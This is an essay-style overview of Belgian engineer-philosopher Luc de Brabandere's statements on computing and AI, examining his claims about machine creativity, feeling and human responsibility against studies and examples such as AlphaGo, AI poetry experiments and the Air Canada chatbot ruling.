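# Luc de Brabandere's interviews and public talks on artificial intelligence and digital ethics

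## Who Luc de Brabandere is and what he said about computers before ChatGPT

Luc de Brabandere is a Belgian engineer and philosopher who advises companies on strategy and creativity and has written about computers since the 1980s. He graduated in applied mathematics from the Catholic University of Louvain in 1971 and ran the information systems of Société Générale de Banque, a Belgian bank, until 1989. Belgium's finance minister then appointed him managing director of the Brussels Stock Exchange, according to Coursalytics' *Luc de Brabandere*, and he left in 1991 to become a consultant. In 1994 he returned to Louvain to study philosophy. Coursalytics dates his degree to 2002 and eSpeakers' *Luc de Brabandere* to 2003, while IMD's *Luc de Brabandere* lists a doctorate in the subject. He joined the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, as a vice president in 2001. In *A Very Short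 History of Critical Thinking* (2026), he used the move to illustrate the fallacy of confusing sequence with cause: "I joined the Boston Consulting Group in 2001, and revenue has since quadrupled."

He has taught at Louvain, the Solvay Brussels School and the École Centrale in Paris, and he co-founded Cartoonbase, an agency that explains business subjects in drawings. His first book, *Les Infoducs* (1985), was about the convergence of telecommunications networks and the coming of the internet, and he has published more than twenty since. He also collected calculating machines for years and has since given them to a museum in Louvain-la-Neuve and to the Brussels Planetarium.

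De Brabandere calls his work corporate philosophy. CEDEP, a French executive-education club where he teaches, sums it up as intellectual rigour when there are no numbers. He thinks companies find it hard to reason without figures, so they need another discipline for questions that have none, and he looks for it in the exact use of words. For example, he points out that calling two companies incomparable is self-defeating, because nobody could reach that verdict without first comparing them. A manager who wants to say something useful has to name the criterion on which the companies differ, and de Brabandere traces that word to the Greek *kriterion*, the rule by which one judges.

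An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output, such as the method for long division. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Generative AI is the wider family of systems that produce text, images or other content on request. According to 1024's *L'intelligence artificielle n'est pas une question technologique* (2024), generative AI reached the general public in 2022, first with the image generator Midjourney in the spring and then with ChatGPT, which runs on a language model, in the autumn.

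### The record of his statements

His public statements on computing and AI are few, and several are reported by other people. The British magazine Philosophy Now has printed two of his articles and lists their dates on its author page, *Luc de Brabandere*. Debongnie (2019) reviewed his book *Petite philosophie de la transformation digitale* for the bulletin *AMA Contacts*. CEDEP's *A humanist in remote working* quotes him from an article in *Philosophie Magazine*. The page is undated but probably from 2021, since it announces sessions for January 2022 and mentions surveys from "earlier this summer". The French bookseller Decitre carries the blurb of a book he wrote with Lina Benmehrez. In L'Écho's *With AI, we have created something that is more intelligent than we* (2024), a journalist for the Belgian business daily put de Brabandere's opinion to the anthropologist Paul Jorion. An interview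 with the business school IMD followed in March 2026.

| Date | Outlet and format | Subject | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | *Les Infoducs*, book | Telecommunications networks and the internet | Summary by Coursalytics |
| 2015 | DLD conference, talk | "Is Technology Making Us Stupid" | Title, from the list by Coursalytics |
| 2019 | *Petite philosophie de la transformation digitale*, book | Digital change in companies | Summary by Debongnie, with one sentence quoted |
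| December 2020/January 2021 | Philosophy Now, article | The history of computing | His own |
| Probably 2021 | *Philosophie Magazine*, article | Remote work | His own, quoted in English by CEDEP |
| Undated, after Facebook became Meta in October 2021 | Book with Lina Benmehrez | Thinking with digital tools | Blurb on Decitre |
| 5 March 2024 | L'Écho, interview with Paul Jorion | Machines and emotions | Journalist's summary |
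| February/March 2026 | Philosophy Now, article | Critical thinking | His own |
| March 2026 | IMD, interview | Managers and AI | His answers to an interviewer |

### Technology and mental models

The 2015 talk took place at DLD, a yearly technology conference in Munich. Its title raised a question that was already seven years old. The Decitre blurb for de Brabandere and Benmehrez's book traces the debate to the summer of 2008, when *The Atlantic* asked on its cover whether Google was making people stupid and *Wired* announced the end of science. The book starts from those two covers. De Brabandere and Benmehrez argue that most people picture the future as the present plus whatever technology offers. They think a new technology makes sense only together with a new mental model, a simplified picture of reality that a person uses to think and decide. They also urge readers to understand the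 limits of artificial intelligence in order to benefit from it, but the blurb doesn't specify those limits.

In the 2019 book, de Brabandere argued that an observer needs a fixed point to see a change, and he used the pair of matter and information as his. People used to believe that matter was unlimited and information limited. According to Debongnie, he thought the reverse was true, and that information had replaced matter at the centre of the economy. He concluded from this that the ordinary world is itself becoming digital, rather than having a separate digital world beside it.

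He also added a fifth cause to Aristotle's four, which explain a thing by its material, form, maker and purpose. He took the fifth, feedback, from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In feedback, the result of a process steers the process, as a room's warmth does with a thermostat. A chapter on computers dealt with a robot in front of a sunset and a "Ringtur" test, named by swapping the syllables of "Turing". Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether a person exchanging written messages with it can tell it from a human. Debongnie mentions these subjects in passing and does not report de Brabandere's conclusions about them.

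De Brabandere applied the same scheme to remote work. After the pandemic, most French employees wanted to keep working from home at least part of the time, but many did not know how to organise it. He told *Philosophie Magazine* that they had misunderstood the problem from the start. The word "digitalisation" suggests moving existing work from one medium to another, so companies filmed their meetings and broadcast their slides, and he thought neither worked. He said a brainstorming session by video could not run like one in a room, and that work had to be reinvented for a changed world. He illustrated the point with an example from the 2019 book, the plastic card that opens a hotel room. As long as people call it a key, they risk overlooking what else it could do, such as expire at checkout or switch on the lights.

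This is a good example of careful naming but weak evidence about remote work, since the surveys that CEDEP cites concern what employees want, not how well they brainstorm on a screen. De Brabandere concluded more broadly that people must remain "master and possessor of the machine", a philosophical position he called non-negotiable. The phrase adapts Descartes, who had promised to make men masters and possessors of nature. De Brabandere also said that digital tools need hardware as well as algorithms, and that they are nothing without the people who build, maintain and use them.

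### Taking thought apart

In the winter of 2020–2021, two years before ChatGPT, de Brabandere gave his most developed account of what a computer is in *Homo informaticus*. He wrote that the history of computing began long before the first electronic machine, which had appeared eighty years earlier. In his view, to program a computer is to simulate thought, and nobody can simulate a thought without understanding it and taking it to pieces. Punning on computing jargon, he said that one has to decrypt a thought before one can encrypt it. People were already taking thought to pieces in ancient Greece, so he considered the principles of computing to be as old as the first systematic work on mathematics and logic, which he represents with Plato and Aristotle.

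The two disciplines then stayed separate for two thousand years. Both were meant to reach undeniable truths by precise laws, and Gottfried Leibniz wondered why no one had united them. He hoped for a symbolic language in which people could settle a dispute by calculating. Ramon Llull, a missionary from Majorca, had imagined something similar in the thirteenth century. De Brabandere treats computing as a partial fulfilment of that hope. He borrows the writer Arthur Koestler's word "bisociation" for the shock of pairing two seemingly unrelated things. (He mistakenly calls Koestler a Nobel laureate.) He organizes his history around three such pairings. Descartes joined algebra to geometry, so that a circle could be written as an equation. George Boole joined algebra to logic in the nineteenth century. Claude Shannon, an American engineer at MIT, joined binary calculation to relays, which are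 switches that an electric current opens and closes.

He adds that the whole dream will never come true, because what is true and what can be proved remain distinct. He is presumably referring to Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic, and that a machine could list, leaves some true statement about numbers unprovable from those axioms. De Brabandere concludes that logic and mathematics are "fundamentally irreconcilable", which goes further than Gödel did. The theorem limits what a single system can prove, and de Brabandere's own history is largely about how much the two fields came to share.

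A small example shows what Boole and Shannon contributed. Let *x* stand for the people who have flu, *y* for those who have a fever and *z* for those who are hot, and let *xy* mean the people who belong to both *x* and *y*. "Everyone with flu has a fever" becomes *x* = *xy*, since picking out the feverish among the flu patients removes nobody. "Everyone with a fever is hot" becomes *y* = *yz*. Now substitute, as in school algebra:

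*x* = *xy* = *x*(*yz*) = (*xy*)*z* = *xz*

The last expression means that everyone with flu is hot. The syllogism has become a calculation that a clerk could carry out without knowing anything about illness.

The algebra can also be used to show that an argument is invalid. One of the invalid syllogisms that de Brabandere takes from Aristotle reverses a true statement: fever makes people hot, so anybody hot must have a fever. If *y* stands for having a fever and *z* for being hot, the premise is *y* = *yz* and the conclusion is *z* = *zy*. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a man who is hot only from running has *y* = 0 and *z* = 1. The premise holds for him, because 0 = 0 × 1, but the conclusion is false, because 1 ≠ 1 × 0.

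When *y* and *z* can only be 0 or 1, their product *yz* is the rule AND, because it equals 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Two switches placed one after the other on the wire to a lamp follow this rule, with 1 standing for a closed switch or a lit lamp. The lamp lights only when both switches are closed. Two switches side by side give OR. An engineer can use such parts to make a circuit that adds. For two binary digits *x* and *y*, the digit to carry is *xy* and the digit to write down is *x*(1 − *y*) + *y*(1 − *x*). One plus one gives a carry of 1 and a written digit of 0, making 10, which is binary for two.

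Other writers tell the story in much the same way. a16z's *How Aristotle Created the Computer* traces a line from logic to computing that culminates in two papers of the 1930s, Shannon's on relay circuits and Turing's on computable numbers. Turing's contribution, at twenty-four, was to show that one machine could compute any sequence that any machine can compute, as The Marginalian's *From Francis Bacon to Hobbes to Turing* (2012) recalls. It does this by taking a description of the other machine as part of its input, which people now call a program.

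### Learning without the rules

The history is sound, but it assumes that people must analyze something before they can simulate it, which is true of logic circuits but not of language models.

Engineers do write an algorithm for a language model, but it is a procedure for learning. The program takes a passage of text and estimates how likely each possible next word is. It compares the estimate with the word that really came next, then adjusts a very large set of internal numbers to make that word score a little higher. It repeats this an enormous number of times on more text. Nobody enters the rule *x* = *xy*. If the finished model correctly completes the argument about flu and fever, it does so using the numbers set during training, and researchers have to examine the model afterwards to find out how, which they are still doing.

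De Brabandere could answer that the training program is an algorithm running on chips made of Shannon's circuits, and that a general-purpose machine of the kind Turing described can run a procedure for learning as well as one for deduction. That is correct, and it defends the genealogy, but not the claim that people must understand a thought before a machine can simulate it. He might also say that text is thought already broken into words, but splitting a sentence into words is very different from knowing why its argument is valid.

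This difficulty predates ChatGPT. In the interview with L'Écho, Jorion recalls the case of Go, a board game with too many positions for a computer to search them all. The program AlphaGo studied games between humans and beat the champions. A successor that started from the rules alone beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. Both results predate *Homo informaticus*, and neither required anyone to write down beforehand what a strong player thinks.

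Rules and learning can also work together. Syllabs, a French company founded in 2006, builds language software that is both probabilistic and symbolic. Berthezène describes this as joining two traditionally opposed worlds, which de Brabandere could call a bisociation.

The weak premise matters for his later claims about the limits of machines, including the opinion L'Écho attributed to him in 2024 that no computer will find a good title for a novel. Nobody has reduced literary taste to rules, which would be a strong reason to agree with him if machines could imitate only what people had already analysed. But machines can learn a skill from examples, so he needs a different argument.

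## What he says machines cannot do

According to Marc Lambrechts, a journalist at L'Écho, de Brabandere maintains that a computer can simulate *gêne* (discomfort or embarrassment) but cannot feel it. Lambrechts reports his view that computers imitate emotions better and better but remain above all heaps of metal or plastic parts, and that they will never find a good title for a novel. Lambrechts raised these views in a March 2024 interview with Paul Jorion, whose new book held that machines are conscious.

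This is a journalist's summary of de Brabandere's opinion, given in a question to Jorion. Lambrechts does not say where or when de Brabandere expressed it. In the English version on Jorion's blog, the sentence about the title ends with a closing quotation mark but has no opening one, so at least that sentence may be de Brabandere's own wording. The missing date matters because Jorion replied that all of this was true until GPT-4, the OpenAI model released on 14 March 2023, and that things had changed radically since.

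### A poem on the third try

As evidence, Jorion tells a story about a Jacques Prévert poem that someone had posted on his blog as something no machine could match. Jorion explained to the machine how Prévert went about it, and he told L'Écho that "on the third try, the poem was better than Prévert's". But he had coached the machine, passed over two poems and judged the third himself, having already taken a side in the dispute. Smart (2023), a Belgian cooperative for artists and other freelancers, recalls a case with less partial judges, though it is only one case and concerns a picture. An image called "The Electrician" won at the Sony World Photography Awards, and according to Smart nobody detected that its author was artificial.

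The sceptics have also relied on single cases. L'Écho's *Intelligence artificielle* describes Jorion's quarrel with the French philosopher Raphaël Enthoven, who argues that a machine will never be a philosopher. Enthoven's main evidence is a 2023 contest in which he and ChatGPT wrote the same school-leaving essay. The graders gave him 20 out of 20 and ChatGPT 11. Neither one essay by an early model nor one poem can settle whether a machine will ever be a philosopher.

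Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested whether readers can tell AI poems from human ones in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They took poems by ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to a living writer, and had ChatGPT 3.5 write others in each poet's style, without picking out the best ones. Then 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a poet and five by ChatGPT, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm, and generally preferred ChatGPT's. Porter and Machery suspect that the AI poems were easier to understand. Most of their readers were not experts in poetry.

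ChatGPT 3.5 is older than GPT-4, so the change that Jorion dates to March 2023 had already happened with ordinary readers, but it took longer with experts. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon reported a comparison in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Graduates of creative-writing programmes and three AI systems wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some trained writers and the rest recruited online, chose between paired passages without knowing their origin.

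When the systems worked only from instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and a lower number means a preference for the human passages. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the trained writers preferred the machine's passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for closeness to the author's style. Much of the difference came from clichés, which the extra training had removed.

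These passages were short and imitated writers who already had a voice, which is easier than inventing one. They are still much better evidence than Jorion's anecdote, and they count against de Brabandere's view of how well a machine can write. They have no bearing on his claim about discomfort, because a reader can't learn from preferring a poem what it was like to produce it, or whether it was like anything.

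### The title of a 300-page novel

De Brabandere returned to his example two years later in *The art of thinking in a digital world* (Haanaes and de Brabandere, 2026), published on 2 March. It is apparently the written version of a 45-minute online conversation about his latest book, which IMD's *Reboot your thinking* (2026) had announced for 26 February. In this version, a writer who has finished a 300-page novel asks ChatGPT for title ideas, some of which might never have occurred to a person working alone. The writer then makes the final choice, and de Brabandere says reasoning alone will not do it: "The last mile is to give up rationality."

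The two versions of the example mix three claims: a machine cannot produce a good title, it feels nothing about the title, and it should not choose it.

In L'Écho in 2024, de Brabandere says without qualification that a machine cannot produce a good title for a novel, but he gives up most of that claim in the 2026 version. If ChatGPT's list contains a title that the writer would never have thought of, and the writer prints it on the cover, then a machine has found a good title in the ordinary sense of the words. De Brabandere could answer that a title becomes good only when somebody chooses it. He says something similar about business strategy in the 2026 conversation, where an idea becomes good when a person decides that it is and accepts the risk. But that definition would make the 2024 claim true whatever machines did.

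The claim about feeling does not come up in the 2026 conversation, but nothing suggests that he has dropped it. The claim about choosing is new. It fits his view that people should not hand responsibility to machines. Building a better machine would not refute it, because it concerns what people ought to do.

He seems to have softened his example but kept his underlying view. L'Écho's version is second-hand, and the publisher's summary of de Brabandere's *The Art of Thinking in a Digital World* (2024), which came out between the two interviews, still says flatly that a machine "can't be creative or responsible".

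Machines were suggesting titles well before ChatGPT. In *A test for a Lovelace machine*, Arenas Rebolledo (2016) describes Titular, a 2010 program that proposes song titles. He says the output of such a tool must differ enough from existing titles that a statistical model of them would count it as an outlier. It must also mean something, since random noise is an outlier too. He judged that Titular met both conditions, which makes its titles new and meaningful, though not necessarily good.

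People often find titles in a similar way, by making a list and arguing over it. F. Scott Fitzgerald considered *Trimalchio in West Egg* and several others for his third novel. Shortly before publication he settled on a worse title, *Under the Red, White, and Blue*, but it was too late to change, and the book came out as *The Great Gatsby*.

De Brabandere's reason for leaving the final choice to a person has another weakness. He says that nobody can choose a title by purely rational reasoning, but a language model doesn't work that way either. It usually picks its next word partly at random from the likely ones, so if the last mile only required giving up pure rationality, ChatGPT could do it too. A better reason to leave the decision to the writer is that the writer knows what the book was for and has to live with its title, but that has little to do with creativity.

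The claim about titles would be easy to test. A publisher could collect titles for some unpublished novels from the authors, the editors and a few models, then ask people who had finished each book to choose among its titles without knowing where they came from.

### Escaping the program

The example reflects a more general argument by Haanaes and de Brabandere that a machine is confined to its own programming. It can find patterns and propose options, but it cannot make a leap that requires giving up its present assumptions altogether. The write-up paraphrases this argument, but it directly quotes the claim "You will never imitate thinking with an algorithm". That claim is hard to reconcile with "Homo informaticus", which described programming a computer as simulating thought. Perhaps he meant only logic in the earlier article, since his book separates logical, creative and critical thinking.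 In an undated interview, Russell Reynolds Associates' *The Business of New Ideas*, he also said that "there is no science to creativity", which may explain why he would doubt that anyone could program it.

Wikipedia's *Computational creativity* connects this argument with Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, but could not originate anything. Turing replied in 1950 that a machine might learn, and that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

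His reply describes current practice fairly well. In Nota's *Interview avec François Fleuret* (2023), Fleuret, a machine-learning researcher, explains that a program's adjustable numbers start out random, because nobody knows the right values, and change little by little until the program works. He compares this to having billions of monkeys type at random until one produces a program for square roots.

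Suppose a program converts kilometres to miles by multiplying them by a number *w*, which happens to start at 2. Given 10 kilometres, the program outputs 20, but the example it is learning from gives 6.2 miles. The output is too high, so the training procedure lowers *w* a little and moves on to another example. After enough examples, *w* settles near 0.62. The programmer wrote "multiply by *w*" and the procedure for adjusting *w*, but didn't enter 0.62 or need to know it.

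The statement that a machine cannot escape its programming can mean two things. One is that the machine only carries out its instructions. This is true, and it severely limits the toy program, which can never convert Fahrenheit to Celsius because that also requires a subtraction. But a large language model has many billions of such numbers, and its instructions allow an enormous range of behaviour. Knowing that it follows them tells us as little about its ideas as the laws of chemistry tell us about a novelist's.

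The statement may also mean that a machine cannot produce anything its programmers did not put in. De Brabandere's argument depends on this meaning, but it is false. The Go program that started from the rules alone had already developed strategies its programmers had not given it.

He could still argue that a model can only rearrange the human writing it was trained on. This is partly right, because a model that learns to predict human text tends towards what people usually write, which leads to clichés. But developers now also have the model attempt a problem many times, use a checker to mark the results, and train the model to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This can lead to solutions that are in no text, and it works especially well where results can be checked exactly, as in mathematics and board games.

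AlphaGo went through a stage of this kind by playing against itself. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, its move 37 looked like a mistake to professional commentators. The program had estimated the chance that a human would play that move at about one in ten thousand, and it went on to win the game. The move comes close to the leap that de Brabandere thinks machines cannot make.

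Jorion gave L'Écho an example from biology. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, predicts that shape. DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had measured, and it has since predicted the shapes of proteins that nobody had measured, so its programmers could not have put those answers in.

Neither program is a language model, but de Brabandere's argument concerns machines in general, so it has to hold for these too.

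### Solving a problem and seeing it differently

De Brabandere's own definitions give him a better reply than the one about programming. He calls innovation the capacity to change things and creativity the capacity to change how we look at them. When two companies merge, the new one exists on paper at once, but he thinks it does not truly exist while its employees still see themselves as belonging to the old ones. He could say that AlphaGo and AlphaFold added to what we know within an existing way of looking at things. People had set the problems and chosen the terms, since the rules of Go had long fixed what counts as winning and biologists had asked for decades how proteins fold.

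This matches part of a list of criteria from the AI researchers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, which Wikipedia reproduces. They describe a creative answer as new and useful, and add that it may require us to reject ideas we had accepted or come from clarifying a vague problem. AlphaGo's 37th move was new and useful, and it forced experts to give up an idea about good play. It did not come from clarifying a vague problem, since the rules of Go are exact.

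However, "Find a title for this novel" is also a set problem, so by this reply his favourite example is something a machine can do, as is most of the work in the jobs we call creative.

The distinction is also less sharp than it looks, because a hard problem is often solved only when somebody sees it differently. De Brabandere's own example of a creative pairing is Descartes, who developed his union of algebra and geometry largely by working on a problem left by the Greek geometer Pappus. His answer changed how people looked at geometry. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Go, where professionals who studied the programs' games began to invade the corners early, which their teachers had considered bad play.

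His view would be stronger if scientists used machines' results for years without taking any new concept from them, or if models left to choose their own questions produced only variations on existing ones. It would be weaker if a model introduced an unrequested definition and specialists then reorganised their work around it. His history of computing suggests an experiment in which a model is trained only on texts from before 1937, including Boole's algebra and telephone engineers' manuals, and then asked how to build a switching circuit with fewer relays. If the model applied Boole's algebra without a hint, it would have made the connection for which de Brabandere admires Shannon.

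### Discomfort in a heap of parts

This evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim that a computer cannot feel discomfort. A chatbot can detect sadness in a message and answer that it is sad too. But people have written a great deal about being sad or embarrassed, and a program trained on their writing will produce such sentences whether or not it feels anything. Its denials of feeling are no better as evidence, since companies also train their models in how to talk about themselves.

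Jorion told L'Écho that he is personally convinced the machine is already conscious, but the only evidence he gave was its abilities. This position is slightly awkward for him because he co-founded the company Pribor to build "self-aware machines" from an understanding of the human psyche instead of "the probability that one word will follow another". GPT-4 works with those probabilities, so if it is already conscious, it is not obvious why the other approach is needed.

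In a comment under the interview on Jorion's blog, a reader cites the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, who distinguished a primary consciousness that we share with other animals from a higher-order kind that came with language. The reader expects the first conscious machine to have only the primary kind. Someone objects in reply that language models have gone straight to the higher-order kind by acquiring language. But this assumes that skill with words implies consciousness, which is the point in dispute.

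The philosopher Gilbert Simondon was already criticising such readings of machines in the 1960s, when he attacked the "mythical" picture of the robot as a human double with a soul. La Vie des idées (2025) recalls his criticism and finds the same mythology in recent warnings about digital minds. The caution is useful, but the fact that people mythologise machines in general does not show that no machine could feel.

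De Brabandere's description of a machine as a heap of metal and plastic doesn't show that it cannot feel. The description doesn't explain why the material matters, and one could just as well call a brain a heap of water and fat. He also needs the premise that feeling depends on a living body. That premise has some appeal in the case of embarrassment, which involves a blush, a faster pulse and a social standing that one can lose. The American philosopher John Searle made a related point when he said that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Those who think that feeling depends on how a system is organised answer that a simulated addition really is an addition. They would expect a machine with the right organisation to feel, whatever it was made of.

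Researchers can look inside a model and check whether its reports about itself match what is happening there, which could expose some reports as mere imitation. But if a report turned out to be accurate, they would still have to decide whether feeling is more like rain, which wets nothing when a computer simulates it, or more like a sum, which is still a real sum when a computer does it.

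## What he asks of managers and citizens who use AI

De Brabandere gives most of his advice about AI in *The Art of Thinking in a Digital World* and in talks about the book, which has two editions. The first, de Brabandere and Benmehrez's *Be logical, be creative, be critical*, is a 118-page essay translated from French that came out between October 2021 and the end of 2022. It starts from the two magazine covers of 2008. Peter Lang, an academic publisher, issued a 200-page edition in November 2024 with a copyright date of 2025. Its catalogue lists only de Brabandere as author, but Haanaes and de Brabandere name two co-authors, Lina Benmehrez and the sociology graduate Jonas Leyder. De Brabandere calls the book his legacy and dedicated it to his seven grandchildren. The Belgian magazine Trends called it a "livre-testament", roughly a last will in book form.

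The subtitle's call to be logical, creative and critical follows the order in which de Brabandere came to the three himself. He explained this in 2022 in *Clarifying your thinking (with Luc de Brabandere)*, an episode of Positive Leadership, the podcast hosted by Jean-Philippe Courtois of Microsoft. He had spent twenty years on pure logic in a bank and a stock exchange, then roughly thirty as a creativity consultant. He turned to critical thinking last, as a grandfather worried about fake news. He also complained that Belgian schools offer no course on thinking. He was about forty and already had a degree in applied mathematics when he learned, from a list of philosophy exams, that logic was a subject.

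Suppose a retailer asks ChatGPT whether to open a shop in Ghent, and the answer is that the shop will succeed because Ghent is rich and all the retailer's successful shops are in rich towns. A logical reader recognizes the argument about fever and heat, since rich towns may have many failed shops too. A critical reader asks where the income figures came from. A creative reader wonders whether the company should still think of itself as a chain of shops.

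### More machines, more thinking

"What's happening now with AI is a reason to think more," de Brabandere told IMD. According to the publisher's summary, his reason is that machines can't be creative or responsible, so people will need to think more as the number of machines grows. The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because adding machines that can't do a task doesn't necessarily leave people with more of that task to do, just as buying a dishwasher doesn't mean having to cook more.

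The argument also needs the premise that machines create more of the work they can't do themselves, which is often true. A manager who asks for ten strategies gets them within a minute, and somebody then has to read them and reject at least nine. De Brabandere welcomes the volume because he thinks the best way to have a good idea is to have many. This version of the argument holds even if machines are creative, so the objections to his views on novel titles don't affect it. But it shows only that there is more to judge, not that managers will judge it, since they can just take the first strategy on the list.

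### Pictures of pipes and markets

De Brabandere uses René Magritte's 1929 painting of a pipe, captioned in French "This is not a pipe", to explain that every mental model is a simplification. A market segmentation is not the market, he says, and a strategy document is not the strategy. People need such simplifications to act at all, but they get into trouble when they forget that they are using one. He connects this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on fast and slow thinking, and calls cognitive bias "the price we pay for speed".

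On the podcast he went further, saying that a model is never true or false and that the only way to assess it is by its usefulness. This is too strong. Sorting customers by age is useful to a retailer only if age correlates with what people buy. If that stops being true, a retailer who never checked will find out from the sales figures.

He also uses this idea to warn about software, telling Courtois that even the most powerful algorithm starts from simplifications that only people can define. Machines that learn from examples weaken this claim, but people still choose the examples and decide what counts as success. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The program's developers had trained it to predict what a patient would cost, as a stand-in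 for how ill the patient was. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly. When the researchers simulated removing the disparity, the share of Black patients among those picked for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

De Brabandere has the same worry about using algorithms to fight fake news. It scares him, he said, "because who has programmed the algorithm?" The question is fair, though human fact-checkers also start from their own assumptions.

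### Changing twice

"To change is to change twice," de Brabandere told IMD. His example is someone who is always late. They can walk faster or schedule fewer meetings, but the change won't last unless they also come to see punctuality differently. In his terms, the first kind of change is innovation and the second is creativity. He told Courtois that Copernicus had no effect on the solar system but greatly changed how people saw it.

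De Brabandere wants companies to change both how they work and how they think about that work. Claeys (2025), in *Creativity isn't a nice to have. It's a survival skill*, summarised a talk de Brabandere gave to marketing executives in Belgium. He reminded them that the first trains looked like stagecoaches, and he contrasted a sailboat fitted with an engine with a boat conceived as a steamboat from the start. By this standard, a company that uses a chatbot to write the same weekly report faster has made only the first change, and it makes the second when somebody asks who reads the report.

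Haanaes and de Brabandere say the change in perception has to come first. De Brabandere's example of the merged company suggests otherwise, because the legal change comes first and the employees catch up later. The economic historian Paul David described a similar sequence in factories that adopted electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. De Brabandere is right that the new equipment wasn't enough, but people may need to work with a technology for years before they can see it differently, so a manager who waits for the right mental model before trying AI could wait a long time.

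He also says little about how to tell a good new way of seeing from a bad one. Claeys reports his example of BIC, which began making lighters and razors after it came to see itself as a maker of disposable products rather than pens. But the cheap pocket perfume that BIC launched in the late 1980s fit the new description just as well, and it flopped.

### Where to start

De Brabandere advises managers not to spend too much time on forecasting and to "be better prepared for a future". This is sensible when a company can take steps that would help in several futures. For example, keeping its data in a form that any supplier's model can read helps whether the present supplier raises its prices, falls behind or closes. But a company can't prepare for everything, and choosing what to prepare for already involves a rough forecast. Claeys's article offers a way to choose, which is to ask how competitors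 would overtake the company if they did.

He also told IMD about a day he spent with a chief executive who was paralysed by competing AI priorities. At the end of the day the executive said, "We are still nowhere, but now I know where I'm going to start." De Brabandere is a consultant describing his own client, and he doesn't say what the starting point was or whether it turned out well. The executive may have felt relieved and still picked the wrong project.

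For such days, he recommended on the podcast asking people for the five words they use most, then continuing the conversation without those words. A board that had to discuss its AI strategy without saying "AI" would soon be talking about aims such as answering customers within an hour or reading contracts faster. People can compare these aims, and some of them may not need AI.

### Citizens and the people behind the tool

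The book is also for teachers and "responsible citizens". De Brabandere and Benmehrez want them to learn to use the internet properly so that it doesn't use them. On the podcast, however, de Brabandere rejected the idea that the internet is using us: "We are using Internet. We use the tool."

The two statements fit together if the danger comes from the people who run the tool. De Brabandere insisted to Courtois that only human beings think, so it makes no sense to say that Brussels is surprised or that a government believes something. In a list of recommended books, he quotes the writer Douglas Rushkoff, who asks whether we direct technology or let ourselves be directed by it "and those who have mastered it". A citizen reading a chatbot's answer should therefore ask who trained the chatbot, what they wanted and how they earn their money.

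De Brabandere also wants citizens to watch their vocabulary. He objects to the phrase "autonomous car" because autonomy is the power to decide for oneself, and no car decides where to go. This objection depends on his definition. Engineers call a car autonomous if it can drive without a human at the wheel, and that matters more to a pedestrian in front of it than who chose the destination. He also thinks we should worry more about connected subjects, meaning ourselves, than about connected objects.

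### Who answers for a decision

In the 2022 podcast, he saw a future for people in "creativity and responsibility", neither of which he could imagine in a machine. His claim about responsibility is the stronger of the two, because improvements in machines would not disprove it.

His fullest argument for it is in the IMD write-up, where it is hard to tell who is speaking. A quotation begins with de Brabandere saying that he does not want to give machines responsibilities. The next sentence, about a CEO whose judgment "no algorithm can replicate", is also inside the quotation marks but reads like the write-up's own commentary. The claim that follows, that an idea becomes good when a person decides that it is, sounds like him again.

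De Brabandere argues that no calculation can guarantee that a strategy will succeed, so somebody has to accept the risk and answer for the result, and a machine can't. Suppose one strategy is certain to earn €3 million, while another has a 60% chance of earning €10 million and a 40% chance of losing €5 million. The second is worth €4 million on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5). But the average alone can't determine whether the company should risk a loss that would put two hundred people out of work. A machine could apply a rule about acceptable losses, but somebody would still have to answer for the rule.

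This is a good reason for a person to decide, but a CEO's approval does not make a reckless strategy good.

Courts have begun to rule on who is responsible for what an AI system says. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. De Brabandere would presumably agree that the chatbot was not responsible. But on the podcast he argued that because only people think, "a government has no responsibility", and the same reasoning would excuse an airline. The law holds organisations responsible without supposing that they think, and Moffatt would probably have got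 nothing if he had needed to find the employee at fault.

A harder objection to leaving responsibility with a person is that the person may not have time to exercise it. If a bank officer has to approve two hundred automated loan recommendations in an eight-hour day, each gets less than two and a half minutes. The officer's signature then does little except give the bank somebody to blame. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb a crash.

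De Brabandere's emphasis on critical thinking allows the reply that, if accepting a risk requires understanding it, the officer should refuse to sign what nobody has checked. By the same reasoning, the bank should either provide time for checking or stop saying that a human made the decision. This makes his position more demanding than it first sounds, and it also assumes that people with time and training will catch the machine's mistakes.

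### What people do with AI's answers

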